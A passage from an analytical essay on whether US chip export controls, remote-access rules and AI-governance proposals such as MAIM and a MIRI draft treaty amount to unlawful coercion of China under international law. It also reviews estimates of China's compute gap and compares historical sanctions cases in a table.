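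Threatening sabotage carries much more legal risk than refusing to trade. MAIM comes close to meeting the demand test because it would make a rival give up its project or lose it. *Refining MAIM*, a critique from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes the threat as a way to "coerce rivals" into limiting AI development. MIRI uses "coerce" in its strategic sense, not its legal one, and doubts that the threat would work, partly because the red lines are unclear. Sabotaging a programme run by the rival government could also meet the control test, and threatening to bomb data centres would ordinarily breach the ban on threats of force.

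There is little legal commentary on the non-forcible part of such plans. *Attacking Big Data*, from the Lieber Institute at West Point, the American military academy, considers cyber sabotage of the data behind China's AI development. It concludes that the vast majority of cyber operations would fall below the threshold of force but would still have to comply with the ban on intervention.

*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to critics, argues that capable states would probably threaten sabotage anyway, and that the right measures could turn this impulse into stable deterrence. That may be right about how states would behave, but secret sabotage would not change customary law, because the government behind it does not claim a legal right to it.

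Economic pressure is more prominent in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, who also work at MIRI. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and supervise those between 10²² and 10²⁴. It would also restrict research that could lead to superintelligence and require clusters of more than 16 H100-class chips to be kept in monitored facilities. The coalition would deny chips and chip-making equipment to states outside the treaty. Its members could use sanctions and visa bans against violators, and might escalate to disrupting a dangerous project by other means.

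A treaty binds only the states that join it, so a sanction's legal status could depend on its target. The coalition would be enforcing a duty if it sanctioned a member that exceeded the training limit, but if it sanctioned a country that never joined, it would be pressing that country to change a policy it was free to choose. Scher and colleagues also suggest that economic sanctions could persuade reluctant states to join. States are free to decide whether to join a treaty, so severe sanctions meant to make them join could meet the demand test.

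The coalition could avoid much of this difficulty by going to the UN Security Council, which can impose duties on every member state when it finds a threat to international peace. In 2004 it required all states to keep weapons of mass destruction from terrorists, whether or not they had joined the relevant treaties. The United States and China are two of the five members with a veto, so a limit they both supported could be vetoed only by the other three.

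The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* makes a more modest proposal, which is to keep China behind by maintaining American chip controls. It argues that selling China three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026 would give it more computing power than it could produce at home until at least 2028. The proposal involves no demand on China and would withhold American goods, so it resembles A's package without a demand and would be the easiest of these plans to defend.

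China has so far objected to such measures in general terms. In July 2026 American officials were reportedly considering sanctions on Chinese companies for distillation (training a model on another model's outputs). China Daily's *US warned over AI sanctions threat* (2026) quotes China's commerce ministry calling this "AI hegemony" and saying the accusations had no factual or legal basis. These objections dispute the grounds for sanctions but do not explain why sanctions would be coercive.

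### How far the restrictions have constrained China

The best-documented effect of the American restrictions is a shortage of computing power. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) examined a data center in Inner Mongolia owned by Huawei, China's largest AI chip developer. They estimated its power capacity from the cooling equipment visible in satellite images, then used Huawei's chip sales to work out which chips it probably contained. They put its computing power at the equivalent of about 81,000 Nvidia H100s, with a plausible range of 36,000 to 141,000.

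Horinger is one of China's largest AI data centres, but it has only about 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Cottier and Bye expect Horinger to remain far behind until at least 2028. The figure compares two sites, not the two countries' total computing power.

The gap in chip production is wider. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) estimates that Nvidia will produce roughly 25 times as much total computing power as Huawei. One reason is a shortage of high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need to move data quickly. But Epoch AI, the research group that published both this estimate and the one for Horinger, calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of usable memory in 2028, its output would be only about 11 per cent of Nvidia's.

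American export controls seem to be an important reason Huawei is behind. Somala and Bye expect Huawei to improve substantially by 2030 but think it unlikely to catch up, because the controls limit its main ways of increasing production and performance. Shilov (2026) reports that Huawei has put off selling its AI chips abroad because it cannot meet demand at home (*Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*).

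Yet Chinese companies continue to develop and run advanced models. On 1 December 2026 DeepSeek published the code it uses to run its V4.1 Flash model on Huawei's Ascend chips (TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026)). According to 凤凰网's *DeepSeek开源昇腾推理代码* (2026), DeepSeek said the chips already handle large-scale user traffic. The model typically begins to answer in about 0.28 seconds on these chips, even though the average input is nearly 100,000 tokens (word fragments).

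The evidence is less clear on training a new model, which is harder than running a finished one. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines a claim by the Chinese company Meituan that it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese chips. It leaves open how close China is to training leading models entirely on its own hardware. In *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, Shan and Patel (2026) write that DeepSeek cannot buy the computing power it needs, but will probably rely mainly on Huawei's technology by 2027 or 2028.

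Whether this amounts to a loss of control depends on how one describes China's choice. If the choice is to have an AI industry, China is plainly carrying it out, but if it is to train models on the same scale as the leading American companies, China mostly cannot do so now. The first description, which is broader, is more reasonable, because the ban on intervention protects a state's freedom to set a policy but does not guarantee that the policy will succeed, and no country has a right to be level with the leader.

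China's better argument is that the United States caused part of its chip shortage by cutting off foreign supply. Another part comes from the United States refusing to sell American chips, which is withholding. But Washington has also restricted what Taiwanese factories may make for Huawei, and it lobbied the Dutch government to keep the most advanced chip-making machines out of China. Where it overrode a willing foreign supplier, it deprived China of something China could otherwise have bought. Nobody has separated the effects of withholding American chips from those of blocking foreign suppliers, and a court would need at least a rough estimate of each.

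Chips rented abroad may be the most important example. In October 2026 the technology site ServerNews, relaying a South China Morning Post report, put China's remote access to foreign computing power in 2026 at the equivalent of about 1 million H100s, or about twelve times Horinger's capacity. The forecast for the end of 2027 was 2.8 million. That forecast predates the American rule on remote access, so comparing it with what Chinese companies actually rent in 2027 may give a first measure of the rule's harm. Even a large shortfall would be clearer evidence of lost computing power than of lost control over policy.

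### The cases compared

The earlier cases show how much the demand, the target's dependence and any pressure on third states have mattered in practice.

| Measure | Demand on the target | Target's dependence | Pressure on third states | Legal outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arab oil embargo, 1973–74 | Change policy towards Israel | High for some importers | Some, to stop resale | No ruling |
| US measures against Nicaragua, 1981–85 | Change policy, though with no formal list | Not measured by the Court | Opposition to bank loans | No intervention found, but the full embargo breached a treaty |
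| US embargo on Cuba before 2026 | Change the political and economic system | Limited after Cuba found other partners | Secondary sanctions | Repeated UN condemnation, no ruling |
| US oil cut-off of Cuba, 2026 | The same, and align with US policy | Very high | Heavy | UN condemnation with fewer votes, no ruling |
| CoCom, 1950–94 | None | Moderate | Some in the early years | No intervention claim |
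| US pipeline ban, 1981–82 | Ease the pressure on Poland | Limited | Heavy | European protest over jurisdiction |
| US sanctions on Iran from 2018 | Twelve published demands | High on foreign buyers of its oil | Heavy | Court ordered humanitarian exceptions under a treaty |
| Blockade of Qatar, 2017–21 | Thirteen written demands | High at first | Little | Rulings on jurisdiction only |
| China's measures against Lithuania, from 2021 | Implied, over the name of an office | Low | Pressure on European companies | WTO case lapsed |
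| US tariff on Brazil, 2025 | End a trial, among other complaints | Moderate | None | WTO consultations, then a US ruling removed the legal basis |
| US tariff threat over Greenland, 2026 | Sell territory | Unclear | Seven other European states | Threat withdrawn |
| US ban on investment in Chinese AI | None | Low | Some, through foreign subsidiaries | No ruling |
| US limits on Chinese researchers | None in the 2020 ban | Low | Little | No intervention ruling |
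| US rule on remote access to chips | None on China | High for the most advanced chips | Warning to states that tolerate evasion | No ruling |

Nicaragua's case is the only one in which a court decided whether economic pressure was prohibited intervention, and the court held that it was not. The targets that won something in court relied on other law. Nicaragua and Iran relied on friendship treaties, and the tariff on Brazil was struck down under American statute law. The strength of the demand made on a state has been a poor guide to whether that state wins, because most of the states facing the clearest demands had no court that could hear their complaint.

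On the facts, the Cuban oil cut-off and the sanctions on Iran combine an explicit demand, serious dependence and heavy pressure on third states. The American measures on Chinese AI include no such demand. Their purpose is closest to CoCom's, but the remote access rule affects foreign companies in a similar way to the pipeline ban. If Washington offered to lift all the measures once China stopped training large models, China's claim would look more like Qatar's, though China is much larger and has its own chip industry.

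Third states have sometimes achieved more by objecting than the main target could. The United States lifted the pipeline ban within five months of extending it to European companies, and it settled with the European Union in 1997 over its Cuban sanctions. The European governments were large trading partners with considerable bargaining power. Malaysia and Singapore have less, and they have so far co-operated with the rule on AI chips.
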